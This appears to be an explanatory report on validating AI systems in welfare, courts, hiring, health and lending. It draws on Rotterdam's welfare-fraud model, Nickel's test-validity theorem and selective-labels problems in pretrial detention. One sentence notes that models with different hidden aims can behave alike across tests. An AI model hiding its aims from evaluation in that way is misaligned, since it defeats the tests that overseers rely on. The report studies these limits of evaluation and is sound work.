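# Governing AI systems that cannot be validated in high-stakes social domains

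## What validation is and why AI rules depend on it

Validation means showing, with evidence, that a system does what its makers or users claim it does, for the people and in the setting where it will be used. Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in welfare, courts, hiring, health care, credit and education depend heavily on validation, because they generally call for this evidence before a system is used in decisions about people. For some systems, nobody can produce that evidence from the available data, however carefully they test.

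From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for payments they were not entitled to. The model used 315 facts about each recipient, from age and neighbourhood to caseworkers' comments, to produce a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked recipients by score and, in an average year, investigated the top 1,000. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by the journalists Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how they obtained the model, its code and, through a mistake by the city, its training data. It reports that some investigations went no further than bank statements while others involved home visits, and that some people lost their benefits over small errors.

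Before calling in those thousand people, an official would want to know how often a high score goes with a wrong payment among the people on the rolls today, and whether "wrong payment" means only fraud or also includes a change of household that somebody forgot to report. The official would also want to know whether the city would do better, or do less damage, by drawing names at random, and whether the model penalises people for their origin.

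### How a test score comes about

Models of this kind learn from examples. Rotterdam's model learned from the files of people the city had already investigated, each labeled as fraud or no fraud. The learning procedure built 500 decision trees in sequence, each correcting the mistakes of the one before, to find patterns that separated the two labels.

A model can also succeed at this by memorising its examples, so developers hold some labelled cases back. They fit the model on one part of the data, the training set, then run it on the other part, the test set, and count the mistakes. This is called the train-test or holdout method. "Anything goes on the training set," as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems puts it, because the model is then tested on cases it has not seen.

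Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, spell out what the resulting number is. Take a model f and n test cases, each with recorded facts xᵢ and a label yᵢ. The test score is the average penalty

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ might be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The official wants to know something else, the expected error

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

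which is the average penalty over the whole population of cases from which the test set came. Nobody observes R(f). Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify estimating it from R̂(f): the test cases are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one and the same distribution, and there are enough of them. Even then the estimate covers that distribution and no other.

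A test score is an inference about future cases. In *No Free Delivery Service*, Nickel (2024) writes that testing serves to "infer, not measure" a model's true error, and that a test cannot justify its own assumptions without circular reasoning. Where researchers control the sampling and draw enough test cases at random from the target population (the people about whom the system will make judgments), the inference is sound and needs no theory of how the world works. He proves that for some data that merely accumulate from social life, no way of computing the score can make the inference sound.

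The gap between the two quantities appears even in favourable conditions. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known image-recognition test, by following its original procedure, established models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, although their ranking held. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction for language models, the systems behind chatbots, between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set is more uncertain, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider one.

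Rotterdam's training data were poorly suited to validation. Around half of the people in the files had broken some rule, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. The files also included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set of the same size would have had about 880, even though age was by far the most important input in the city's internal evaluations. A test set drawn from the same files would also have too few young people. Even if it included all 52, they were a fair sample of young recipients, and the model erred on a fifth of them, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

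The meaning of a score can depend on the population used as the baseline. The city's own evaluation found the model 50 percent better at predicting fraud than random selection. Of every 100 suspicions, roughly 32 would be correct if the baseline is the 21 percent found in the random sample, or about 75 if it is the rate in the training files. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist whom the journalists consulted, described the model's error curve as "essentially random guessing".

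### Construct, internal and external validity

Researchers who build psychological and educational tests have long divided validation into parts, and writers on AI have borrowed their terms. The definitions here follow *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026).

A score has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures. Rotterdam's label was "fraud", but the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Re-examining benefit recipients*, describes the target as a payment that did not match the recipient's actual situation. That category is much wider than fraud and includes honest mistakes.

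Internal validity is the degree to which the evidence supports the claimed relationship within the setting studied, rather than another explanation. Braun and colleagues give a hypothetical example. If anonymous tips uncover more fraud than neighbourhood sweeps do, and women enter the files mostly through tips, a model will learn to associate women with fraud. Mukundan and colleagues point out that splitting such files at random into training and test sets does not help, because the same artefact appears in both sets.

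A finding has external validity if it carries over to the people, places, times and working routines in which the system will operate. US hospitals adopted a model from the records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalized patients, as Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) recount in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*.

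Validation is still possible for some tasks. Mukundan and colleagues cite the detection of diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The disease has a clinical definition and visible signs, and specialists can grade the same images to provide a reference. The evidence supports using AI for this task, but whether a system should guide referrals in a particular clinic needs further study.

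### Accuracy, benefit and hidden properties

People who say that a system "works" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.

The train-test method addresses whether a system predicts accurately. The claim that using the system improves outcomes is about a policy, which includes what staff do with the predictions and how people respond. Liu and colleagues discuss an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which suggested that the system had little or no effect on students' success. By contrast, a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that graduation rates were 7 percentage points higher with advising guided by student data. Better models alone do not ensure better outcomes. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models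 did well alone, but participants who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than those who relied on their usual resources. Using a system can also improve outcomes when its predictions are inaccurate. For example, a trial of AI-assisted diagnosis may succeed because clinicians caught the model's errors.

To show that Rotterdam's system was beneficial, evaluators would have to compare it with the city's other ways of choosing whom to call in, and account for the harm of investigating people who had done nothing wrong.

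The remaining claim is that the system has no dangerous hidden property, such as a tendency to single out one group or to fail badly in rare conditions. Average accuracy is nearly useless for checking this, because a property that affects few cases barely changes the average. Braun and colleagues tested for such properties directly by making two copies of the training data, listing everyone's Dutch as poor in one and good in the other, and running both through the model. The model was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people when their Dutch was listed as poor. The journalists could run this test because they had the model file, but without the fraud labels they could not check whether the model made more mistakes about one group than another.

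The city's paperwork would not have settled the question, because the register entry states that the algorithm processed no information on age, and the city's internal evaluations contradict this. The entry also records that the city examined whether inputs such as language skills could stand in for origin, could not rule out bias, and stopped work on an improved model. Testers can prove that a dangerous property exists by finding it, but if they find nothing, they have evidence only about what they looked for, with the access they had.

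### Untested, too costly to test, impossible to settle

Evidence can be missing for different reasons. Often nobody has looked for it. Rotterdam could have obtained some by running a script in its code that checked whether the model flagged people of a given sex, age or district too often, but the city confirmed that it never did.

Some tests are possible in principle but cost more than anyone will pay. To learn how well the model judged recipients under 27, the city could have chosen several hundred of them at random and investigated each one fully, but this would have been expensive and intrusive for people who had done nothing wrong. Nickel makes the same point about modern AI in general, whose domains have grown so large that covering them with controlled samples would be prohibitively expensive. Liu and colleagues distinguish targets that are impractical to measure, such as a detailed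 assessment of each patient's health needs, from those that are fundamentally unobservable, such as true criminal behaviour as opposed to arrests.

Then there are claims that the available data cannot settle under any assumptions that one could defend. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Mukundan and colleagues use the example of epidemic case counts, which depend both on how many people are infected and on what share of infections doctors detect. A thousand recorded cases could mean ten thousand infections with a tenth detected, or two thousand with half detected. More generally, let o stand for everything observed and z for the hidden quantity. Any rule q(z | o) for guessing the hidden from the observed gives a joint distribution

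p_q(o, z) = p(o) q(z | o),

and all of these agree exactly on the observations p(o), whatever they imply about z. Collecting more observations of the same kind pins down p(o) more precisely and does nothing to choose between the rules. Only a different kind of data, or an assumption that somebody can justify on other grounds, will do that.

Only claims in this last group are unvalidatable in the strict sense. The word describes a claim about a system, given a data source and a use, not the system itself. Rotterdam's files might support a claim about recipients in their forties without settling the same claim about recipients in their twenties.

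Rules may have to treat a test that nobody will pay for like a test that nobody could perform. Neither protects the person facing a home visit, and a regulator who waits for an unfunded study may wait indefinitely. The difference still matters when the regulator decides what to ask for next, because funding or a legal duty can produce expensive evidence. The organisation that objects to the cost is often the one that would have to pay it.

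### Current guidance and its missing case

The AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, makes validation a condition of deployment. In the accompanying playbook, item 2.5 of *Measure*, the part on testing, calls for the system to be "demonstrated to be valid and reliable" and for its limits to be documented. It lists construct, internal and external validity, and warns about stand-ins for things no one can observe directly, such as honesty or the propensity to commit a crime. The next item calls for a separate demonstration that the system is safe. NIST is revising the framework, which still relies on testing. In August, NIST (2026) noted that the framework "specifically calls for" test, evaluation, verification and validation. The EU's AI Act and a US federal memorandum on government use of AI also rely on such evidence.

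NIST acknowledges in its playbook that collecting data that reflect a system's full range of operation is often difficult and "sometimes impossible". It instructs organisations to properly document the risks they "will not – or cannot" measure. This instruction doesn't distinguish between refusing to measure a risk and being unable to, and it leaves open whether the system may go ahead.

Some legal scholars want regulation to rely even more on validation. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, argue that regulators have relied too much on explainability, the requirement that people be able to understand a system's reasoning. They write that explanations of complex models are often unreliable and can lead users to trust bad advice. Validation examines outputs, so it can work even when a system's inner workings are opaque. They would keep explanations where the cost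 is reasonable but make validation, before and after deployment, central to regulation.

The case against relying on explanations is strong, but its weak point is the assumption that validation is available to replace them. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel sort systems into four types: valid and explainable, valid but opaque, explainable but "pre-valid", and neither valid nor explainable. They treat the pre-valid type as provisional until more testing is done, and they consider outright prohibition in some cases for the last type. An opaque system whose validity no available test can establish or refute does not clearly fit any of these types. They come close to this problem in their final sentence, which leaves to future research how far anyone can truly assess validity.

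A rule that requires validation therefore needs a provision for systems that can neither pass nor fail it. If the regulator approves such a system, the people assessed by the system will be subject to errors that nobody can measure. If the regulator rejects it, the public may lose benefits that nobody can measure either, and the decisions go back to caseworkers, interviewers or judges whose own methods may never have been validated.

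## When test data cannot show how a model performs

Nickel, a researcher at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, gives a mathematical reason to think that systems which can neither pass nor fail validation are common enough to need their own rule. In *No Free Delivery Service*, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, he argues that for some predictions about people, a test on the available data cannot reveal a model's true error, whatever the model and however the score is computed. His main example is film recommendation, where little is at stake, and the proof depends on assumptions that need checking before anyone applies it to welfare or hiring.

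The ratings on a film site can be laid out as a table with a row for every user and a column for every film. Each cell holds the rating that the user would give the film, but only a few of these ratings are known. A recommender system predicts the rest. Developers usually test it on some of the known ratings, which is called the holdout method, and Nickel asks whether the result is informative about how well the system predicts the unknown ones.

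### Records that nobody sampled

Nickel calls data collection passive when someone takes records as a social system produces them, and active when a researcher controls which cases to observe. Passively collected records come from a sampling distribution S, while the cases people want predictions for follow a target distribution T. On a film site, S depends on what the site recommended earlier, which films are already popular, and users' habit of rating films they like. Nickel takes T to be uniform, so every pairing of a user with a film counts equally.

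Active collection can make S and T match, and then testing works. If the penalty for each mistake lies between 0 and 1, and a researcher draws m test cases independently from T, a standard inequality guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the test score is within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2m)

of the true error. For 1,000 random cases and δ = 0.05, that is about 4.3 percentage points. The guarantee holds for any model.

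Passive records also tend to have heavy tails, which means that a few people and items account for a large share of the records while most have very few. One cause is popularity that feeds on itself, as when a site promotes the films that others already watch. If K is the number of records for a user or film chosen at random, Nickel assumes that

P(K > k) = u(k) k^(−α),

where u changes slowly with k, and α sets how quickly the share falls. With α = 2 and u constant, a quarter as many users have more than 100 records as have more than 50.

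Nickel points to the same pattern in large databases of facts, and he argues that the limit also applies when language models answer questions, because people have written a lot about some subjects and almost nothing about others. That extension is less well supported, because his proof covers two-way tables, while a fact links three things: a subject, a relation and an object. He leaves the full three-way case to future work.

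### Possible worlds and test-validity

The rank of a table is the smallest number of basic patterns needed to build every row by scaling and adding. If each viewer's ratings were a mixture of a taste for action and a taste for romance, the ratings table would have rank 2. A higher rank means more complicated tastes.

Take a table of three rows and three columns, and suppose that its rank is 2. The first row is (1, 0, 1) and the second is (0, 1, 1). The third begins with 4, and nobody has seen the rest of it. Because the rank is 2, the third row must be a mixture of the other two:

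4 × (1, 0, 1) + b × (0, 1, 1) = (4, b, 4 + b).

Any value of b fits the seven known cells, so the third row could be (4, 0, 4), (4, 2, 6) or (4, 50, 54). A developer who checks predictions against the known cells will therefore give every candidate a perfect score. One more observation in the third row determines b. If the last cell is 6, for example, then b is 2.

Each complete table that fits both the data and the assumptions is what Nickel calls a possible world. Let f now stand for a possible world, h for the model under test, and L_f(h) for the model's expected error in that world over the target distribution T. The evaluator has only an estimate θ, computed from the test data by some method. For a tolerance ε and a permitted risk δ, the setting is (ε, δ)-test-valid if there is at least one model h for which

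P(|θ − L_f(h)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

Nickel holds the data fixed and takes the probability over the possible worlds, weighting each equally. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, for example, the estimate must be within 0.05 of the true error in at least 90 percent of the worlds. One model that meets this standard is enough for validity, so a setting is test-invalid only if the estimate fails for every conceivable model.

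Suppose a model fills in the third row of the small table as (4, 3, 7). It matches every known cell, so its test score is 0. Its true error, the average squared error over all nine cells, is 2(b − 3)²/9. With ε = 0.5, the test score is close enough to the true error only if b lies within 1.5 of 3. This holds in a tenth of the worlds if b can be anywhere within 15 of 3, and in a hundredth if b can be anywhere within 150. As the range grows without limit, the share shrinks to zero.

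### How many records each person needs

Describing a row in a table of rank k takes k numbers, one weight for each pattern. Each known cell gives one equation for those weights. A row with fewer than k known cells leaves at least one weight free, as b was free above, and the same holds for columns. So each row and each column needs at least k known cells.

To state this condition, Nickel uses a network that links each user to the films that user has rated. One deletes every user and film with fewer than k links. Removing an obscure film may leave one of its viewers with too few links, so one repeats the deletion until everyone left has at least k. What remains is the k-core. Lemma 2 of the paper concerns tables of rank up to k where at least one user or film lies outside the k-core. For every tolerance ε and every model h, it gives

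P(|θ − L_f(h)| ≤ ε) = 0.

The lemma covers squared error and several other common penalties, and it applies however θ is computed. Statisticians often correct for unrepresentative data by giving extra weight to under-represented kinds of cases, and the lemma covers those corrections too. In the small table, an evaluator can reweight the seven known cells in any way, but none of them depends on b.

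Being in the k-core is necessary but not sufficient for test-validity. Suppose two viewers have rated only films A and B, giving each 2 stars, and two other viewers have rated only films C and D, giving each 3 stars. If the table has rank 1, the k-core condition requires one rating per person, and everyone has given two. Yet these ratings don't determine how the first pair would rate film C or how the second pair would rate film A. Rank 1 requires only that those two unseen ratings multiply to 6, so they could be 3 and 2, or 1.5 and 4.

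Theorem 1 combines the k-core condition with heavy tails. If there are n users and their numbers of records follow the power law, the expected number V of users for whom test-validity can hold satisfies

E[V] ≤ n u(k) k^(−α).

Nickel's example matches Book Crossing, a well-known collection of book ratings, and has 100,000 users, α = 2.38 and a minimum of eight ratings per user. The share of users with at least k ratings is then (8/k)^2.38. For rank 10, tests can therefore be valid for at most 58.8 percent of users (0.8^2.38). The limit falls to 11.3 percent for rank 20 (0.4^2.38) and 0.2 percent, or about 245 people, for rank 100 (0.08^2.38). These are upper limits because a user with k ratings can still fall outside the k-core. The curve also leaves out any readers with fewer than eight ratings.

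Nobody knows the true rank of readers' tastes. Incomplete ratings can show that an assumed rank is too low, but not that it is high enough. For example, the seven known cells of the small table fit a complete table of rank 2, but also one of rank 3 whose last row is (4, 2, 7).

### Why more of the same data helps so little

An obvious response is to keep collecting. Nickel considers a domain of ten million entities with α = 2.5 and a minimum of five records each, and asks how many further records must arrive, on average, before a randomly chosen entity turns up once. His lower bound is

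(5 × 10⁶)^3.5 / (2.5 × 5^2.5) ≈ 2 × 10²¹,

or roughly 250 billion records for every person alive. Filling the gaps by hand is hardly easier. More than 9.9 million of the ten million entities have fewer than 100 records, so a test for a world of rank 100 would need new data on nearly all of them.

The first of these numbers is far too pessimistic for the setting of Theorem 1. Nickel derives it by giving the i-th entity a chance proportional to i^(−3.5) of appearing in the next record, which makes the last entity about 3 × 10²⁴ times rarer than the first. The power law in Theorem 1 is much milder, and in this example every entity already has at least five records. If new records were spread across entities in proportion to their existing records, a random entity would appear again after about 12 million new records on average. The entities with the fewest records would reach 100 on average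 once the dataset had grown twentyfold. A film site might collect that much data, but a welfare office can't investigate everyone twenty times as often.

Adding records also helps only if some eventually fall in the empty cells. Otherwise the question stays non-identifiable, like the epidemic counts described earlier. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in scientific discovery, shows that if two mechanisms generate exactly the same data but imply different answers, any method of analysis must be wrong at least half the time under at least one of them, whatever the sample size. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that neither more computation nor more capable AI can recover a quantity that the data do not identify.

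### The film-rating experiment

For evidence from real data, Nickel used MovieLens 100k, a dataset from the GroupLens research group at the University of Minnesota that recommender researchers have used for years. It contains 100,000 ratings by 943 users of 1,682 films, so about 6 percent of the cells in the table of users and films are filled. He fitted 100 different tables of rank 50 that each reproduced the known ratings almost exactly, then compared their values in the cells without ratings.

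For half of those cells, the largest disagreement among the 100 tables exceeded 77 percent of the rating scale, or about three stars where the maximum possible difference is four. Between any two tables, the median disagreement was 23 to 49 percent of the scale, or roughly one to two stars, depending on the pair. A model that predicted one table perfectly would be badly wrong about others, and the known ratings give no reason to prefer any of them.

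The fitting procedure rewarded each new table for differing from the earlier ones, so the experiment measures how far apart the worlds can be, which may be much farther than they typically are. Heavy tails are only part of the explanation. A table of this size and rank has 50 × (943 + 1,682 − 50) = 128,750 free values, more than the number of ratings, so the ratings could not have determined it even if they had been evenly spread.

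Later work has mostly approached the problem in other ways, without answering the theorem itself. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, made a more direct check on a larger MovieLens dataset. Other researchers had asked 51 active users how much they wanted to see each film in a broad pool. Parajuli and colleagues ranked 97 model configurations by the usual test on existing ratings, ranked them again by these fuller judgments, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

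The best agreement under any test design was 0.43, meaning the two rankings put about 71 of every 100 pairs of models in the same order. On the target the researchers considered most practical, getting films of strong interest into a list of ten, it was at most 0.29. Under the test design with the highest agreement, the two best models by the fuller judgments came 40th and 38th. The agreement is poor but better than chance, so Nickel's statement that test error on such data "can not be informative" seems too strong when the purpose is to choose between models. However, an evaluator who can roughly order models still doesn't know how often any of them is wrong. The study also lends some support to his choice of rank 50, since many of the models it compared use between 32 and 256 hidden dimensions of taste.

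### Groups that are harder to test

The k-core condition can hold for one group of people and fail for another. Nickel calculated, for each occupation in MovieLens 100k, the share of users with enough connected ratings for test-validity at rank 60. It was 67 percent for technicians and 14 percent for homemakers. The small size of the groups makes this contrast less reliable. A copy of the user file in *dataframes cheatsheet*, a public code repository, lists 27 technicians and 7 homemakers, so the percentages correspond to 18 people and 1 person. One more homemaker with enough ratings would have doubled that group's figure. The calculation also assumes that both groups have equally complex tastes.

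When a group leaves fewer records, as with those seven people, evaluators can learn less about how a model treats it. This differs from the familiar problem of a model being less accurate for a minority. The recommendations for homemakers might be excellent, but nobody could show it. If they were terrible, the average score would barely change, because it comes mainly from people with many ratings. Rotterdam had the same difficulty because it had few files on recipients under 27.

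Evaluators can make their claims more defensible by dropping the people they cannot test. Recommender researchers often do this by keeping only a dataset's k-core, in which every user and item has at least k interactions. Parajuli and colleagues cite earlier work in which this filtering removed large portions of users and made results look better by excluding the cases where the algorithms did worse. GroupLens had already removed everyone with fewer than 20 ratings before Nickel began. A regulator who reads a test report for a welfare or hiring system should therefore ask how many people the evaluators left out and who those people were.

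### Which assumptions carry the result

Nickel's conclusion that the score is right with probability zero depends on letting the unknown cells take any value, but real ratings have limits. Suppose every entry of the small table must lie between 0 and 10. Then b lies between 0 and 6, and the test score of 0 is within the tolerance of 0.5 in half of the worlds. An evaluator who reported an error of 0.5 instead would be within the tolerance in 71 percent of them. No other combination of model and estimate does better, so the setting is still invalid for anyone who wants 95 percent confidence. If someone could justify believing that b lies between 1.5 and 4.5, the original score would be within the tolerance in every remaining world.

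A more serious objection is that Lemma 2 depends on how many cells are known, not on how they came to be known. Taken literally, it would also rule out a thin random sample, in which most people have one record. Yet a random sample of 1,000 cases does reveal the average error to within a few points, by the inequality that Nickel quotes. The two results are compatible because they use different probabilities. The inequality concerns how often a random draw of test cases from a fixed world would mislead. Test-validity depends on the share of possible worlds, given the data, in which the score would be right, and it gives equal weight to worlds where the unseen cells look nothing like the seen ones. Nickel attributes the failure to thin data combined with a mismatch between S and T, but for average error the mismatch is the main problem. It takes many records per person to work out each person's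 unseen cells, but far fewer to learn how often a model errs overall, provided that the cases are drawn at random.

The same reply applies to reweighting. If evaluators knew each cell's chance of entering the data, and none were zero, they could give rare cells more weight and get the right average over repeated draws, though heavy tails would make the result very noisy. With passive data, nobody controls those chances, so evaluators have to make assumptions about them. *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation* (2025) describes a related method in which the evaluator names a source of bias, such as popularity or earlier exposure, and then transforms the data so that the remaining gaps can be treated as random. This works to the extent that the named bias is the real one.

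Because a test cannot check its own assumptions, Nickel wants as few of them as possible. He is less strict than the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s, which average over every conceivable world and conclude that no learning method beats any other. Critics replied that the real world is more orderly than that. Nickel assumes some order, in the form of low rank, and still finds that tests fail. But researchers in other fields often accept stronger assumptions and argue for them openly. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), on the use of AI to measure things from text and images, compares lacking a random validation sample to lacking a randomised experiment. In both cases, researchers can still draw valid conclusions if they add assumptions, which in AI measurement are partly about how the models behave. For instance, someone who estimates crops from satellite images may have ground measurements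 for one region but need results for another without them. To trust the estimates for the second region, they need good reasons to think that the model errs in the same way in both.

The uniform target, which gives every case equal weight, is also open to dispute. Hardly anyone needs a good prediction for each of the 1.6 million pairs of users and films in MovieLens 100k, and a site may care mostly about films that people are likely to watch. Nickel accepts that valid inferences are possible for cases like those already in the data. Equal weight is easier to defend in public services, because a recipient is no less entitled to a correct decision when the office has few records about them.

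Theorems on the formal verification of AI systems concern what can be proved, so they do not depend on a shortage of data. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers a record x that contains an input, a system's output and the policy the output should satisfy. The complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that prints x. He shows that in any fixed, sound proof system, no proof can establish both that x complies with the policy and that K(x) > n once n exceeds some threshold. Otherwise a short program could search through all proofs, stop at the first such proof and print x, contradicting the claim that K(x) > n. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every complicated case of compliance, but the theorem does not establish this, because it does not rule out proofs of compliance alone. For example, if a policy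 requires a vehicle to keep two metres' distance, a program can check a long and complicated record by measuring the distance. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, describes a limit of evidence much like Nickel's: if models with different hidden aims behave alike throughout a set of tests, more results from the same tests will not distinguish them.

### From film ratings to welfare, hiring and health

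The theorem applies to another field only if the predictions fill in a table that links two kinds of things, such as people and films. The records must also accumulate passively and be too sparse for the table's complexity. The empty cells must matter, and there must be no justifiable assumption strong enough to fill them.

Rotterdam's welfare model fails at the first step. It predicted one outcome for each recipient from 315 facts, so the k-core has no direct counterpart. The reasoning about possible worlds still applies, because the files came from past investigations and were unrepresentative of the people on the rolls. *Position* also has a result that fits this case better. When the observed cases cover only a small part of the possible combinations of facts, the data do not determine what happens in the rest. If every young recipient in the files had lived in the same district, for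 example, two models could agree on every file but disagree about young people elsewhere, and testing them on the files would not show which was more accurate. But whether a payment is correct depends on things like income and household, which an investigator can usually establish, so investigating a random sample of recipients would measure the model's average error. In welfare, then, the missing evidence could usually be obtained if someone paid for it, although small groups and rare combinations of facts remain hard to cover.

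Hiring looks more like the film table. A platform that matches applicants to vacancies could have a row for each person, a column for each job, and in each cell how well that person would perform. Someone who has held three jobs fills three cells, which would be too few even for a world of rank 4, and employers observe performance only for the people they hire. The uniform target fits poorly because it includes predictions nobody needs, such as how an accountant would perform as a surgeon. Hiring systems also use facts about each applicant that Nickel's analysis leaves out. These facts narrow the possible worlds only if people with similar CVs perform similarly in similar jobs. The validity of the test then depends largely on that assumption, and the platform's records may contain too little data to check it.

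Health records raise the problem in another form, because they reflect how staff deliver care as well as the patient's body. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) examines the assumption that the same bodily state leads to the same outcome in every environment. Developers would need this assumption to apply a model's biological findings from one hospital at another. Observational records can neither confirm nor refute the assumption when it is taken alone. When it is combined with a further assumption, it makes predictions that the records could contradict, but the records still could not confirm it. In medicine, laboratory work or trials can sometimes support such an assumption. An employer who wants to assume that a good record at one firm predicts a good record at another usually has much less evidence.

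## When the decision hides or changes the outcome

A court or a bank can have hundreds of thousands of detailed records and still lack the outcomes it needs to test a system, because its own decisions determine which outcomes it sees. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have committed another offence, and if a bank refuses a loan, nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Such records have selective labels, meaning they contain outcomes only for people who received a certain decision. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

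### Pretrial detention with invented numbers

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. In a hypothetical court with 1,000 defendants, judges detained 400 and released 600, of whom police arrested 90 again before trial.

Suppose the court wants to know what the rearrest rate would be if its judges released everyone. The rate among the released was 15 percent, but the judges released those people partly because they seemed safe. If the police would have rearrested none of the 400 detainees, the overall rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9 percent. If they would have rearrested all of them, it is 490, or 49 percent. The court's records fit every rate in between equally well. Records on a million defendants in the same proportions would leave the same range, because its width is the share of defendants detained.

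Now a vendor offers a tool that flags 300 of the 1,000 as high risk. The judges had detained 250 of those 300, and of the 50 they released, the police rearrested 15. The tool's precision is the share of flagged people whom the police would rearrest if judges released them all. It could be anywhere from 5 percent (15 of 300) to 88 percent (265 of 300).

To narrow this range, the vendor might argue that judges detain the people who worry them most, so the flagged detainees must be at least as risky as the flagged people who went home. At least 30 percent of the detainees would then have been rearrests, and the lower limit rises to 30 percent. Other assumptions give other ranges:

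| Assumption about the 250 flagged detainees | Lowest precision | Highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 88% |
| At least as risky as the flagged people released | 30% | 88% |
| At least as risky, and at most twice as risky | 30% | 55% |
| Exactly as risky | 30% | 30% |

The court's records are the same in every row, so the assumption does all the work of narrowing the range.

The vendor could also truthfully report that, among released defendants, those the tool flagged were about twice as likely to be back in custody, at 30 percent against 14 percent. But when all 1,000 defendants are counted, including those who were detained, the rate among the 700 the tool did not flag could be anywhere from 11 to 32 percent. Without any assumptions, the tool might be flagging the safer people, and even the 30 percent floor does not quite rule this out.

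Whether the vendor's assumption is believable depends on why judges detain people. Judges are supposed to consider risk, and they see things in court that never reach the file, which supports the assumption. But the charge alone can decide whether someone is detained. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder, or for allegedly violating a domestic violence protective order, may be ineligible for release. Someone held on a murder charge could be less likely to be arrested again than a habitual shoplifter.

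Judges may also be poor at ranking risk. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk. Unrecorded influences on the judges, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood, seemed to add noise rather than useful information. If the invented court's judges behaved like that, its flagged detainees would be roughly as risky as the flagged people it released, and the tool's precision would be closer to 30 percent than 88. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports the economist Ashesh Rambachan's later estimate that at least 20 percent of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

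### Which part of the answer is missing

Let Y* be 1 if the police would rearrest a defendant after release and 0 otherwise, let D be 1 if the judge released the defendant and 0 if not, and let x stand for the facts in the file. Then

P(Y* = 1 | x) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, x) P(D = 1 | x) + P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, x) P(D = 0 | x).

The records supply every term on the right-hand side except P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, x), the rearrest probability among detainees. Two models can give completely different values for this term while matching on everything the records supply. As with the epidemic counts described earlier, more data of the same kind won't show which model is right.

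A model trained on released defendants estimates only P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, x). Using it for everyone is harmless if, among people with the same file, the judge's decision is unrelated to what they would do if released, and if every kind of defendant has some chance of release. Unrecorded information breaks the first condition, and rules like New Hampshire's can break the second. In credit scoring, training and testing only on accepted applicants is common and is called the "known good-bad" approach. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) warns that this approach can be highly misleading, especially for comparisons between groups.

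The missing outcomes also hide one kind of error more than the other. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes consulting for a small-loans company that wanted to automate its lending. When the AI system would have refused someone whom a loan officer had accepted, the company could tell from the repayment record which of them was right. When the system would have accepted someone whom the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no record. The lender can therefore see the mistakes that cost it money, but neither the lender nor a regulator who relies on its records can see the wrongful refusals, which hurt applicants.

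One way to fill in missing outcomes is to trust the experts where they all agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues tried this with 83,311 calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county records whether a child later goes into care outside the home only if a call worker decides to investigate. Where workers almost never investigated a certain type of call, the researchers entered the missing outcome as "no placement". They also built an artificial version of the data in which workers were always right when they confidently declined to investigate. In that version, a model trained only on investigated calls did badly on the others, and testing it on investigated calls didn't reveal the problem. The method changed little on the real data because few calls were so clear-cut. It also depends on the experts being right, and it can't distinguish a prejudice that all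 the workers share from expertise.

### What differences between judges can recover

Partial identification means using data to narrow an unknown quantity to a range when the data cannot determine its exact value. The range of 9 to 49 percent above is a simple example. Court data can often narrow such ranges further, because some judges release more people than others and scheduling largely determines which judge hears a case.

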